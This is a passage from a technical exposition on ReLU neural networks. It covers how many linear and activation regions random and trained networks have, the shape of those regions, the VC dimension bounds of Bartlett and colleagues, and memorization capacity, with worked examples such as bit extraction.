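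The approximation theorems do not cover activation regions. A linear program can quickly check whether a given activation pattern occurs, which makes the parity method possible for these regions. However, each run of the method requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time.

Exact counting can use little memory even when it takes a very long time. For activation regions, an algorithm can go through all 2^U patterns, check each with linear programs, and store only the current pattern and the running total. For affine regions, storing all the maps found so far could take too much space. Stargalla and colleagues instead go through every affine map whose coefficients are small enough for the network to produce, and search for a pattern that gives that map. Neither procedure is practical, because even a network with four layers of 16 units has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ conceivable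 patterns. The search by Gaines and Bi visited only the 5 million or so that occurred.

### A slice count is not a global count

Because of these limits, researchers usually report, for large networks, region densities along lines or across planes. These figures are exact for the slice but can give very little information about the total. In a one-layer network with 100 units in general position, a typical line crosses all 100 boundaries and meets 101 activation regions, whatever the number of inputs. The whole network has 5,051 regions with two inputs and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, with 784 inputs. A typical plane through the 784-dimensional input space still meets only 5,051.

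Even for a fixed number of inputs, the density along lines does not determine the count. Suppose 50 units divide a square with evenly spaced vertical lines and another 50 with horizontal ones, which gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 regions. If all 100 lines are vertical, there are only 101 regions. Random lines would give both networks the same average density, because the average number of crossings depends only on the total length of the boundaries, which is the same for both.

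## How many regions random and trained networks have

A network whose weights give it the maximal number of regions can lose most of them when those weights change slightly. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of its linear pieces disappeared. They also proved that when all of a network's weights are random, as they are before training, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units, whether the network is deep or shallow.

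### Why each unit adds about one breakpoint

In a network with one input x, let z(x) be the weighted sum that a hidden unit receives, excluding its bias. The unit switches on or off wherever z(x) crosses minus the bias, so the number of breakpoints it adds is at most the number of times the graph of z crosses a horizontal line at this random height.

In a deep network, z can zigzag many times, but this does not raise the average number of crossings unless the slopes are steep. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and z has slope 1 or −1 throughout an interval of length 1. If z rises steadily from 0 to 1, the threshold lies in its range with probability ½, and z then crosses it once. If z instead makes 100 short moves up and down between 0 and 0.01, it crosses any threshold in that range 100 times, but the threshold lies there with probability 0.005. The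 average number of crossings is ½ in both cases.

Hanin and Rolnick's general formula has the same form. The expected number of breakpoints in an interval I is

the sum over all units of ∫ E[ |z′(x)| × ρ(z(x)) × a(x) ] dx, with x running over I.

Here E is the average over random weights and biases, and ρ is the probability density of the unit's threshold given the other parameters. The factor a(x) is 1 if a path of active units leads from the unit to the output, and 0 otherwise. The formula requires the weights to have a joint probability density, and the biases to have one for any given weights. If the slopes are moderate on average and no threshold value is too likely, each unit contributes at most a constant per unit of length. For the usual random weights, Hanin and Rolnick also prove a lower bound of this kind. Both bounds also hold for lines through a higher-dimensional input space.

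Depth affects the upper bound only through the slopes. With the usual random weights, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, the limit on the slopes grows exponentially with the sum of 1/n over the hidden layers, where n is the number of units in a layer. This sum is about 0.09 for three layers of 32 units, but 10 for twenty layers of two units, which is the shape of the sawtooth network. The sawtooth network's weights are also far from typical, since the slopes double at every layer and the thresholds sit exactly where the zigzag crosses them.

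Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, work out the constant for networks with one input. As the layers become infinitely wide, a unit in any layer switches exactly once on average over the whole real line. The expected number of pieces is therefore U + 1, plus terms that grow more slowly than U. The breakpoints from layer l have the density

(1/π) × s/(x² + s²), where s = σ√(l/2)

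and σ is the standard deviation of the biases. Half of them lie within a distance s of zero, so the breakpoints of the eighth layer are twice as spread out as those of the second, but there are no more of them per unit. Almost every breakpoint reaches the output, because the next layer blocks it only if all the units there are off.

For three hidden layers of 32 units, this gives about 97 pieces. The maximum for the same architecture is 33³ = 35,937.

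### The bound for several inputs

In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick extend the result from lines to regions of any dimension. The theorem covers feed-forward ReLU networks with one output and no shared weights, under four assumptions:

- The weights have a joint probability density.
- Any set of biases has a joint density, given all the weights and the other biases.
- The gradients of the units' inputs are moderate: for every unit, every input x and every m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ᵐ is at most C_grad to the power m.
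- The biases are not too concentrated: the joint density of any k of them, given all the other parameters, is at most C_bias to the power k.

Then, for every sufficiently large cube in the input space, the expected number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by its volume, is at most

(T × U)^n0 / n0! if U ≥ n0, and 2^U otherwise,

where T depends only on C_grad and C_bias.

The exponent n0 comes from counting the points where boundaries meet. With two inputs, the number of regions grows with the number of crossings between pairs of boundaries. U units form about U²/2 pairs, so if each pair crosses a roughly constant number of times, the number of regions is of order U². With n0 inputs, n0 boundaries meet at a point, and there are about U^n0/n0! ways to choose them.

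Hanin and Rolnick give a heuristic argument, but no proof, for the total number of regions over the whole input space. With the usual random weights, the gradients have the same covariance in every layer, so a unit in a late layer should on average add as many regions as one in the first. The total should then be close to that of a one-layer network with the same number of units U, which is about U^n0/n0! when U is much larger than the input dimension n0. For 96 units and two inputs, this is 96²/2 = 4,608.

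| Three hidden layers of 32 units | Typical count | Maximal count |
|---|---|---|
| One input | About 97 | 35,937 |
| Two inputs | About 4,608 | Between 44 million and 148 million |

With two inputs, the maximum is thus at least 9,500 times the typical count.

The exact counts by Gaines and Bi allow an independent check. They trained networks with layers of 16 units to separate three clusters of points and enumerated all the regions. The table compares their average counts with the number Zaslavsky's formula gives for a single layer with the same total number of units.

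| Hidden layers | Four inputs, measured | Four inputs, one layer | Five inputs, measured | Five inputs, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

The heuristic is accurate to within about 10% for networks with four inputs, but about two thirds too high for the deepest networks with five inputs. The maximum number of regions for four inputs and four layers is at least 600 billion, nearly a million times the measured average.

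Almost all choices of weights give a one-layer network the same number of regions, so the variance is zero, but the number varies with the weights in deeper networks. Among Gaines and Bi's networks with four inputs and three layers, the standard deviation was 72,000, about a third of the average.

The theorem gives no useful limit on the total number of regions when the inputs are images. With 784 pixels and 96 units, U is smaller than n0, so the bound is 2⁹⁶ regions per unit of volume. That is already the maximum for the whole input space, and a one-layer network typically has that many. The finding that networks have few regions therefore applies to networks with few inputs, and to lines and planes through the input space of networks with more inputs.

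### Training on handwritten digits

The theorem's assumptions can hold for trained networks too, but training could make C_grad and C_bias very large. Hanin and Rolnick therefore measured the effect of training on fully connected networks of several sizes, using MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy on test images.

They counted the regions along lines that pass through the origin and a random training image, with 100 lines for each of six training runs. Before training, the number of regions was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 epochs (passes through the training set). The biases started at small random values instead of the usual zeros. With zero biases, multiplying an input by a positive number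 never changes its activation pattern, so a line through the origin would meet only two regions.

Planes through the origin and two training images gave the same result. The count started at about U²/2 (1,800 for three layers of 20 units), then fell and recovered, but never grew exponentially.

Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. The distance to a unit's boundary is approximately the gap between z(x) and the threshold, divided by the length of the gradient of z, and the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of these values over all units. Over 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as the digits, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/U and 1.5/U throughout training. In a network with four layers of 16 units, individual distances differed by many orders of magnitude, which suggests that there are many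 tiny regions.

The average distance grew at first and then shrank, while the number of regions fell and then rose. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the network first learns general patterns, which needs only large regions, and later fits individual examples with smaller ones.

### Attempts to train networks towards more regions

Digits may be too easy to require many regions. Fitting random labels should require more, because neighbouring points often have different labels and the network's output has to change direction between them. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 units on MNIST after replacing a fraction of the labels with random ones. They ran the training 40 times and counted regions along 100 lines, where the theory predicts about 96. The count stayed near this value throughout. Networks that memorised more random labels had slightly more regions, but never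 more than a small multiple of the initial number.

They then trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs on random points in the plane with random binary labels. The prediction for this architecture in the plane is 4,608 regions. The actual number rose during training, and it rose more when there was more to memorise. The hardest task was an exception, because the network essentially failed to learn it.

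Changing the training settings did not increase the number of regions much either. With 5,000 random points, a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.001 produced the most regions, but only a small multiple of 4,608. Training failed at a rate of 0.01.

Another option was to start from larger weights, which Raghu and colleagues had suggested would produce more regions. A scaling argument suggests that this should make little difference. Multiplying every bias by c enlarges the whole pattern of regions by a factor of c without changing their number, because the new network's output at cx is c times the old network's output at x. Multiplying all the weights by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases in layer k by cᵏ, and Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that this also roughly preserves the number of regions. In their experiments, the scale of the initial weights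 had no strong effect on the count before or after training. Among networks that reached the same accuracy, those that started with larger weights had more regions, but a badly chosen scale made high accuracy harder to reach.

These experiments show only that ordinary training from random weights did not produce exponentially many regions. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restrict the weights so that a network of depth d starts with exactly 2ᵈ regions and keeps them throughout training. On convex functions of one variable, the resulting approximations were several orders of magnitude more accurate than those obtained by training from random weights. Gradient descent can evidently use exponentially many regions if the network starts with them. Milkert and colleagues describe their extension to several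 inputs and non-convex functions as preliminary.

### Exact counts for random labels

Qi and colleagues repeated the test with random points and labels in the plane. They used three layers of 32 units and counted every region inside the square from −1 to 1. The prediction of 4,608 is for the whole plane, so these counts are not directly comparable with it. Each entry is an average over five runs.

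| Training points | Before training | Epoch 100 | Epoch 10,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 68 | 41 |

With 500 points the number of linear regions more than tripled by epoch 10,000, and with 10,000 points it fell by 94%. Qi and colleagues call the fall "expressivity saturation" and attribute it to increasing task complexity.

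However, the network trained on 10,000 points failed to form an effective boundary between the two classes. In an earlier version of the experiment, *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, Qi and Wei (2023) report that accuracy begins to fall at 2,000 points and that beyond a critical number of points the network cannot fit the data. This is unsurprising, since the network has only 2,274 parameters to fit 10,000 random labels. A network that cannot find a pattern can do little better than predict roughly even odds everywhere, and an almost constant function needs few regions.

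The average count of 68 regions also shows how far the network had degenerated. Each unit whose boundary crosses the square adds at least one region, so on average at most 67 of the 96 units switched between on and off within it. The remaining units, at least 29 on average, were always on or always off there and added no bends to the function.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks use fewer regions for harder tasks that they succeed in learning. Up to 500 points, more memorisation went with more regions, as in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, and both sets of experiments had an exception where training failed. The intermediate cases are harder to interpret because the count was already lower with 1,000 points than with 500, although Qi and Wei place the drop in accuracy at 2,000.

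Qi and colleagues also varied the training method for 5,000 points. At epoch 10,000, the standard setup with the Adam optimiser had 452 regions. Switching to Xavier initialisation gave 579, and switching to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave 962. They conclude that the collapse does not depend on the configuration, because all three counts are below the initial 1,151. But changing the optimiser alone more than doubled the count, and 962 is only 16% below the starting value. SGD may have changed the network less in the same number of epochs, or it may have fitted the data differently. Without the three networks' accuracies, we cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the optimiser. With 10,000 points, adding a skip connection to the standard setup did not prevent the collapse, and 115 regions remained.

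The five runs are probably not fully independent. Before training, the standard deviation of the counts across runs is at most three regions, far less than expected from independent random weights in a three-layer network. The runs may have shared their starting weights, in which case the averages are weak evidence about other initialisations.

On data with a learnable structure, the counts rose. After 100 epochs, the same architecture had 1,725 regions on a dataset of two interlocking half-moons and 2,505 on one with five ring-shaped classes. With random labels in three dimensions, networks with three layers of 32 units started with about 12,657 regions in the cube from −1 to 1. After 100 epochs, they had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. The largest increase in the plane, to 4,229 regions, was less than fourfold, while the architecture's maximum is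 in the tens of millions.

### The shape of the regions

Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, the average region of a fully connected ReLU network has at most 2 × n0 faces, whatever the width and depth. With two inputs, the average region therefore has at most four sides. The two-input case follows from drawing the boundaries one piece at a time. Each line that cuts a polygon in two adds one polygon and at most four sides, because the new side belongs to both halves and the line splits at most two old sides. The average therefore never exceeds four.

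Measured averages are close to this limit. In the networks with four layers of 16 units, the average was 7.85 faces for four inputs (limit 8) and 9.80 for five inputs (limit 10).

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, had earlier proved similar limits for special cases, such as deep networks with two inputs or with zero biases. They interpret the simple shapes as a bias of ReLU networks towards simple functions. Gaines and Bi's theorem weakens that interpretation because it applies to almost all weights, including those that produce close to the maximum number of regions. A small average number of faces therefore does not distinguish a typical network from an extremely complicated one. Fan and colleagues construct networks whose average is far higher, but only by letting some weights grow without limit.

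The maximum number of faces per region is more informative, because a region can have as many faces as the network has units. Fan and colleagues trained a network with five inputs and two layers of 20 units to predict which COVID-19 patients were at high risk. The total number of regions fell during training, while regions with 10 to 13 faces became more common. None of the regions they found had more than 22 faces, although a network with 40 units can have regions with up to 40.

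They also examined a convolutional network trained on MNIST, using a random search for the faces of the regions around 200 random inputs. They found an average of 1,677 faces per region, out of a possible 26,796. This is close to 2 × 784 = 1,568, but Gaines and Bi's theorem does not cover convolutional networks. Random inputs are also more likely to fall in large regions than in small ones.

Regions that contain training data tend to have more faces than the rest. Gaines and Bi found this for Californian house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with regions containing data tending to have more than 2 × n0 faces. For the two image datasets, they examined only the last layers of the network. In the image classifiers, regions with data were also more likely than others to extend to infinity. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its boundaries between the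 classes, which would leave many data points in the outer regions. For house prices, where the network has to fit a value at each point, regions with data were more often bounded.

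## The VC dimension of ReLU networks

A region count describes one network with fixed weights, whereas the VC dimension describes all the classifiers that an architecture can compute as its weights vary. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used it in 1971 to bound how far the test error of any classifier in a class can exceed its training error.

### Shattering and the growth function

A class of classifiers that label each input 0 or 1 shatters a set of m inputs if it can produce all 2ᵐ labellings of them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. The growth function at m is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on any m inputs, so the VC dimension is the largest m for which the growth function equals 2ᵐ.

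For example, a half-plane classifier labels the points on one side of a line 1 and the rest 0. Three points that form a triangle have eight possible labellings. A line that separates one corner from the other two gives six of them, because there are three corners and either side can be labelled 1. A line that misses the triangle gives the other two, so half-planes shatter these three points. They cannot shatter three points on a straight line, because no half-plane can give the middle point a different label from the other two, but the definition requires only one set that can be shattered.

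Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, whose diagonals cross, so no line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other. The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore 3.

Half-planes can label m points in the plane in at most m² − m + 2 ways. This growth function gives all 8 possible labellings for three points, but only 14 of 16 for four points and 92 of 1,024 for ten. For any class with finite VC dimension v, the growth function equals 2ᵐ up to m = v and then grows at most like mᵛ.

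To use a ReLU network with one output as a classifier, we label an input 1 when the output is positive and 0 otherwise. The number of parameters does not by itself limit the VC dimension of a class. For example, the class of classifiers that label x by the sign of sin(ax) has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension. ReLU networks have finite VC dimension because their output is piecewise polynomial in the parameters.

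### How large the VC dimension is

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019) determine the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks almost exactly. Their L counts the output layer, and their networks may have connections that skip layers.

- The VC dimension of every architecture is at most of order W × L × log W.
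- For given W and L, some architecture reaches order W × L × log(W/L), provided that L exceeds some constant and W exceeds a constant times L.
- The VC dimension of every architecture is also at most of order W × U, and some architectures reach this order.

The first two bounds agree up to a constant factor unless the number of layers L is almost proportional to the number of parameters W. For example, if L is at most W^0.99, log(W/L) is at least a hundredth of log W. If L is proportional to W, the VC dimension can reach order W², which matches an upper bound that Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995.

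Half-planes have three parameters and a VC dimension of 3. But deep ReLU networks can shatter far more points than they have parameters, and the excess grows in proportion to the depth.

### The upper bound and cells in parameter space

The proof of the first bound fixes m inputs and lets the parameters vary. Take the network v × max(0, wx + b) + c, which has one hidden unit and four parameters, and fix the inputs x = 1 and x = 2. The hidden unit receives w + b for the first input and 2w + b for the second. The lines w + b = 0 and 2w + b = 0 divide the plane of all pairs (w, b) into four cells. Within each cell, the unit has the same state for each input throughout, so both outputs are polynomials in the parameters:

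| State at x = 1 | State at x = 2 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | c | c |
| On | Off | vw + vb + c | c |
| Off | On | c | 2vw + vb + c |
| On | On | vw + vb + c | 2vw + vb + c |

The signs of the two outputs are the labels. In the first cell the outputs are equal, so both inputs receive the same label.

These cells lie in parameter space, while linear regions lie in input space. For a hidden unit with weight w and bias b, the boundary wx + b = 0 is a point on the x-axis when w and b are fixed, and a line in the (w, b) plane when x is fixed. Fixing m different inputs divides the (w, b) plane into 2m cells, but the unit divides the x-axis into at most two linear regions regardless of m.

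For a general network, let nᵢ be the number of units in layer i, and Wᵢ the number of parameters in layers 1 to i together. The proof goes through the layers in order:

1. For each fixed input, a first-layer unit receives an affine function of its own weights and bias. There are n₁ × m of these functions, and their signs divide parameter space into cells.
2. Within a cell, each first-layer unit outputs either 0 or its affine function. A second-layer unit multiplies these outputs by its weights and adds them up, so it receives a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the parameters. The signs of these n₂ × m polynomials divide each cell further.
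3. In the same way, each unit in layer i receives a polynomial of degree at most i in Wᵢ parameters, within every cell that the earlier layers leave.
4. Within each cell left after the last hidden layer, the network's m outputs are polynomials of degree at most L, and their signs are the labels.

The proof then needs a limit on how many combinations of signs such polynomials can have. Warren's lemma, from 1968, provides it. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, M polynomials of degree at most D in V variables, with V no larger than M, have at most

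2 × (2e × M × D/V)^V

combinations of signs, where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 polynomials of degree 2 in 10 variables, this is about 5 × 10³⁰, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰¹ conceivable combinations. The lemma does for parameter space what Zaslavsky's formula does for input space, except that the boundaries can be curved.

Layer i therefore splits each cell into at most 2 × (2e × m × nᵢ × i/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ parts. Multiplying these limits over all L layers, with n_L = 1 for the output, gives an upper bound on the growth function. A network that shatters m inputs produces 2ᵐ labellings, so this product must be at least 2ᵐ. But 2ᵐ grows exponentially with m, while the product grows only like a power of m, so m cannot be too large. Write

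S = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L and R = n₁ + 2n₂ + … + L × n_L.

The product is then at most 2^L × (2e × m × R/S)^S. For networks with more than two units, Bartlett and colleagues solve for m and obtain

VC dimension ≤ L + S × log₂(4eR × log₂(2eR)).

S is at most W × L, and the logarithm is at most of order log W, so the bound is of order W × L × log W.

A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of four units has 12 + 20 + 5 = 37 parameters. Here S = 12 + 32 + 37 = 81 and R = 4 + 8 + 3 = 15, so the VC dimension is at most 814. On 2,000 inputs, the network can produce at most 2⁸⁹² of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ labellings. These limits are probably far too high for such a small network, because the proof assumes that every layer splits every cell as often as Warren's lemma allows.

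### A bound from the number of units

The bound of order W × U comes from writing the label as a logical combination of polynomial inequalities. For example, in the network w₃ × max(0, w₁x) + w₄ × max(0, w₂x), the label is 0 if both units are off. If only the first is on, the label is 1 exactly when w₃w₁x is positive, and the other two cases are similar. Two inequalities determine which units are on, and three more determine the label.

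Goldberg and Jerrum proved that a class with W parameters has VC dimension at most 2W × log₂(8eDs) if s polynomial inequalities of degree at most D determine every label. For a ReLU network with U units, fewer than 2 × 3^U inequalities, each of degree at most U + 1, cover every combination of unit states. The logarithm of 3^U is proportional to U, so the bound is of order W × U.

This is the lower of the two upper bounds when the layers are narrow, with fewer than about log W units each. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (Yang, 2024) combines the two bounds for networks with L hidden layers of n units, which have about n²L parameters and nL units. Their VC dimension is at most of the order of n²L² × log(nL) or n³L², whichever is smaller. For a fixed width, the bound is therefore of the order of L², without a logarithm. The same bound applies to the pseudodimension,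 the corresponding measure for functions with real-valued outputs.

### Why early parameters count for more

The sum S counts a first-layer parameter L times, because it appears in the polynomials of every layer, but an output-layer parameter only once. Bartlett and colleagues call S/W the effective depth, which lies between 1 and L. The upper bound on the VC dimension is of order W × (S/W) × log U.

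Suppose two networks each have two inputs and four hidden layers, with 50, 2, 2 and 2 units in the first network and 2, 2, 2 and 50 in the second. The first has 267 parameters and an effective depth of 4.46, while the second has 219 parameters and an effective depth of 1.93. The formula gives upper bounds of about 15,200 and 6,200 on their VC dimensions.

Comparing upper bounds does not prove that the first network shatters more points, but the networks that Bartlett and colleagues build for their lower bound also have most of their parameters near the input.

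### The lower bound and bit extraction

To prove the lower bound, one chooses a set of inputs and shows that, for every way of labelling them, some network produces those labels. The method, called bit extraction, stores a table of labels in the binary digits of a few weights and then reads off the digit for a given input. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir used it in 1998 to prove a lower bound of order W × L.

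Take a table with three rows and four columns:

| Row | Labels | Weight in binary | Weight in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.0110 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.1011 | 0.6875 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |

The network has seven inputs, three to pick a row and four to pick a column. For row 2 and column 3, the row inputs are (0, 1, 0) and the column inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0). There are 12 such input vectors, one for each entry of the table.

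A single unit in the first layer multiplies the three row inputs by the weights 0.375, 0.6875 and 0.0625 and adds the results. For row 2, it outputs 0.6875.

The next layers extract the binary digits. The first digit of a number z between 0 and 1 is 1 if z is at least ½. Doubling z and subtracting this digit moves the remaining digits one place to the left:

| Step | z | Digit | 2z − digit |
|---|---|---|---|
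| 1 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at ½. But z is always a multiple of 1/16, and the function max(0, 16z − 7) − max(0, 16z − 8) equals 0 for z ≤ 7/16 and 1 for z ≥ 8/16, so it gives the correct digit for every possible value of z.

Finally, the network selects the digit for the requested column. It adds each column input to the corresponding digit, subtracts 1, and applies ReLU. The result is 1 where both numbers are 1 and 0 elsewhere. For column 3, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1) give (0, 0, 1, 0), whose entries sum to the label, 1.

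Any of the 4,096 possible tables requires changing only the three weights in the first layer. The network therefore shatters all 12 inputs.

A network that reads a table of r rows and c columns one digit at a time needs units (U) and layers in proportion to c, and parameters (W) in proportion to r + c. It shatters r × c inputs, which is of order W × U if the table has at least as many rows as columns. With 1,000 rows and 20 columns, the construction by Bartlett and colleagues has 103 layers and 1,642 parameters and shatters 20,000 inputs.

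The factor log(W/L) comes from extracting several digits at once. For blocks of eight digits, the construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2⁸ = 256 equal parts and uses a small subnetwork for each part to detect whether z lies in it. The part that contains z determines its first eight digits. Each block takes five layers, whatever its length, so 800 layers can read 159 digits one at a time or 1,272 in blocks of eight. Reading in blocks of eight takes about 776,000 parameters, which a network with tens of millions can accommodate.

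If the block length is half of log₂(W/L), most of the parameters remain free to store rows, and the number of columns grows like L × log(W/L). Networks cannot extract digits at a higher rate because their number of linear pieces is limited, so a better lower bound would need a different method.

Bit extraction requires very precise weights. In the example with 20 columns, each row weight has 20 binary digits, and the ramps that detect digits have slopes of about a million or more. If a computer stores each weight in q bits, an architecture can compute at most 2^(q × W) different classifiers, so its VC dimension is at most q × W at any depth (16W for 16-bit weights). At a fixed precision, the growth with depth must therefore stop eventually.

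The construction also needs at least eight layers. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites it for networks with one hidden layer, where it doesn't apply. The paper's lower bound for these networks, of order W log W, is still correct. Some networks with one hidden layer of threshold units, which output 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, have a VC dimension of this order. Two ReLU units that form a steep ramp can replace each threshold unit on any finite set of inputs.

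### Other activation functions

The same layer-by-layer proof works for other piecewise-polynomial activation functions, and shows how the bound's dependence on depth changes.

| Activation function | Upper bound | Lower bound for some architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant, such as a threshold | W log W | W log W |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as squared ReLU | WL² + WL log W | WL log(W/L) |

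A threshold unit outputs a constant, 0 or 1, within each cell. The next layer's pre-activations are therefore affine functions of that layer's own parameters and don't depend on earlier ones. Each parameter is counted only once, so S equals W and the factor L disappears from the bound.

With squared ReLU, the degree of the polynomials more than doubles at each layer, reaching 1,023 in the tenth layer, compared with 10 for ReLU. The bound depends on the logarithm of the degree. This logarithm is now proportional to depth, so the bound gains a second factor of L. No one has found networks whose VC dimension grows with the square of the depth at a fixed number of parameters, and bit extraction cannot produce them. The bound of order W × U also holds for these networks. For sigmoid networks, whose activation function is smooth, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*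 gives a much weaker general upper bound, of order W²U².

The quadratic bound is still in use. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (October 2026), Ni, Guo and colleagues applied the older VC bounds to networks whose units compute a power of ReLU. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks with spline functions on their connections can be rewritten as such networks. Ni, Guo and colleagues concluded that approximating every function in a standard class of smooth functions to a fixed small error requires a number of spline coefficients that grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs.

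An upper bound on an architecture's VC dimension limits how accurately it can approximate all the functions in a rich class. Such a class contains functions with a small bump up or down at each of many points, in any combination. An architecture that can approximate all of these functions closely enough reproduces the signs of the bumps, and so shatters the points.

Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, prove such limits for the average error over the input space, whereas earlier proofs covered only the largest error at any point. For functions of two inputs whose slope is bounded, a network with W parameters and L layers has an error on the worst function in the class of at least order 1/√W with piecewise-constant units, 1/√(LW) with ReLU and 1/W with piecewise-polynomial units, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the limit therefore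 requires four times as many parameters with piecewise-constant units, while doubling both the parameters and the layers is enough with ReLU.

Deep ReLU networks can come close to their limit with bit extraction. According to *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), they can represent a piecewise-polynomial function on a regular grid of N cells with about √N parameters.

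### Networks with equal layers

The lower bound by Bartlett and colleagues holds for specially built networks with few connections. Most networks in practice have densely connected layers, often with similar widths. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* that the result carries over to ReLU networks with L hidden layers of n units each, whose VC dimension is of order n²L², up to a logarithmic factor. These networks have about n²L parameters, so this is again the number of parameters times the depth. The lower bound follows, by the bump argument, from theorems on how well such networks approximate smooth functions.

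Kong and colleagues also prove a new bound for networks of threshold units. If each hidden layer except the last has s additional linear units, which pass on their input unchanged, the VC dimension is of the order of the larger of n²L and nsL², again up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires s to be between 1 and n, and the width and depth to exceed a constant and a logarithmic term. With 100 layers of 1,000 threshold units, the two expressions are equal when each layer has ten linear units. Beyond that, the VC dimension grows in proportion to s, and when s reaches n it has the same order as for a ReLU network. The linear units have little effect on the number of parameters, but they can carry a number with many digits from layer to layer, while a threshold unit passes on only one bit.

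Without linear units or skip connections, a deep threshold network can have a VC dimension far below W log W. With one input and 100 threshold units in the first layer, that layer's output is constant on each of at most 101 intervals. Later layers can change the label of an interval but cannot divide it, so the network can shatter at most 101 points, even if later layers have millions of parameters. With n0 inputs and n units in the first layer, that layer limits the VC dimension to the order of n to the power n0. The order W log W in the table is the largest value over architectures.

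### Shattering some sets or every set

A network has VC dimension at least N if it can shatter one set of N points, meaning that it can label them in every possible way, and bit extraction uses a set chosen for this purpose. Sontag proved in 1997 that a network needs at least on the order of N parameters to shatter every set of N distinct points. A deep network with W parameters may therefore shatter some sets of about W² points, but when N is more than a constant times W, there are sets of N points that it cannot shatter.

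Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, study how the spacing of the points affects memorization capacity. For N evenly spaced points with two labels, they cite a construction by Yang that memorizes the points using a network of width n and depth L, with n²L² of order N. This matches the upper bound on the VC dimension up to logarithms. Doubling both the width and the depth multiplies the number of parameters by about 8 and the number of points the network can memorize by about 16.

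For arbitrary points in the unit ball that are at least a distance δ apart, Yang and Yang construct a network in three stages. The first projects the points onto a line, scaled so that any two are at least 2 apart. The second divides them into blocks and looks up two long numbers for each block, one that lists the positions of the block's points and one that lists their labels. The third extracts these entries, compares each position with that of the current input, and outputs the label where they match. With a fixed number of input dimensions and C possible labels, the network satisfies

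n²L² × log n ≤ constant × N × (log(1/δ) + log C).

Points that are closer together need more digits to specify their positions, which explains the log(1/δ) term. If δ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/N, the result has the same order as for evenly spaced points, up to logarithms. If the points can be exponentially close together, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N, as Siegel proved in 2026 for two labels.

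Yang and Yang prove their lower bounds using the same division of parameter space into cells as Bartlett and colleagues' proof. They fix a fine grid of candidate points and count how many combinations of N points and labels the networks in each cell can fit.

Bit extraction works only when the labels come from a finite set. If the N target values can be any real numbers in an interval, a network needs at least N parameters to fit every choice of values exactly, however deep it is and however well the points are separated. This is because the N outputs are a piecewise-polynomial function of the W parameters, and the image of such a function cannot contain an N-dimensional box if W is smaller than N.

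## How region counts and VC dimension are related

The VC dimension of a class depends on how much its members differ in the labels they give. A class containing only the sawtooth function with 2²⁰ linear regions has VC dimension 0, because shattering even one point requires two classifiers that label it differently.

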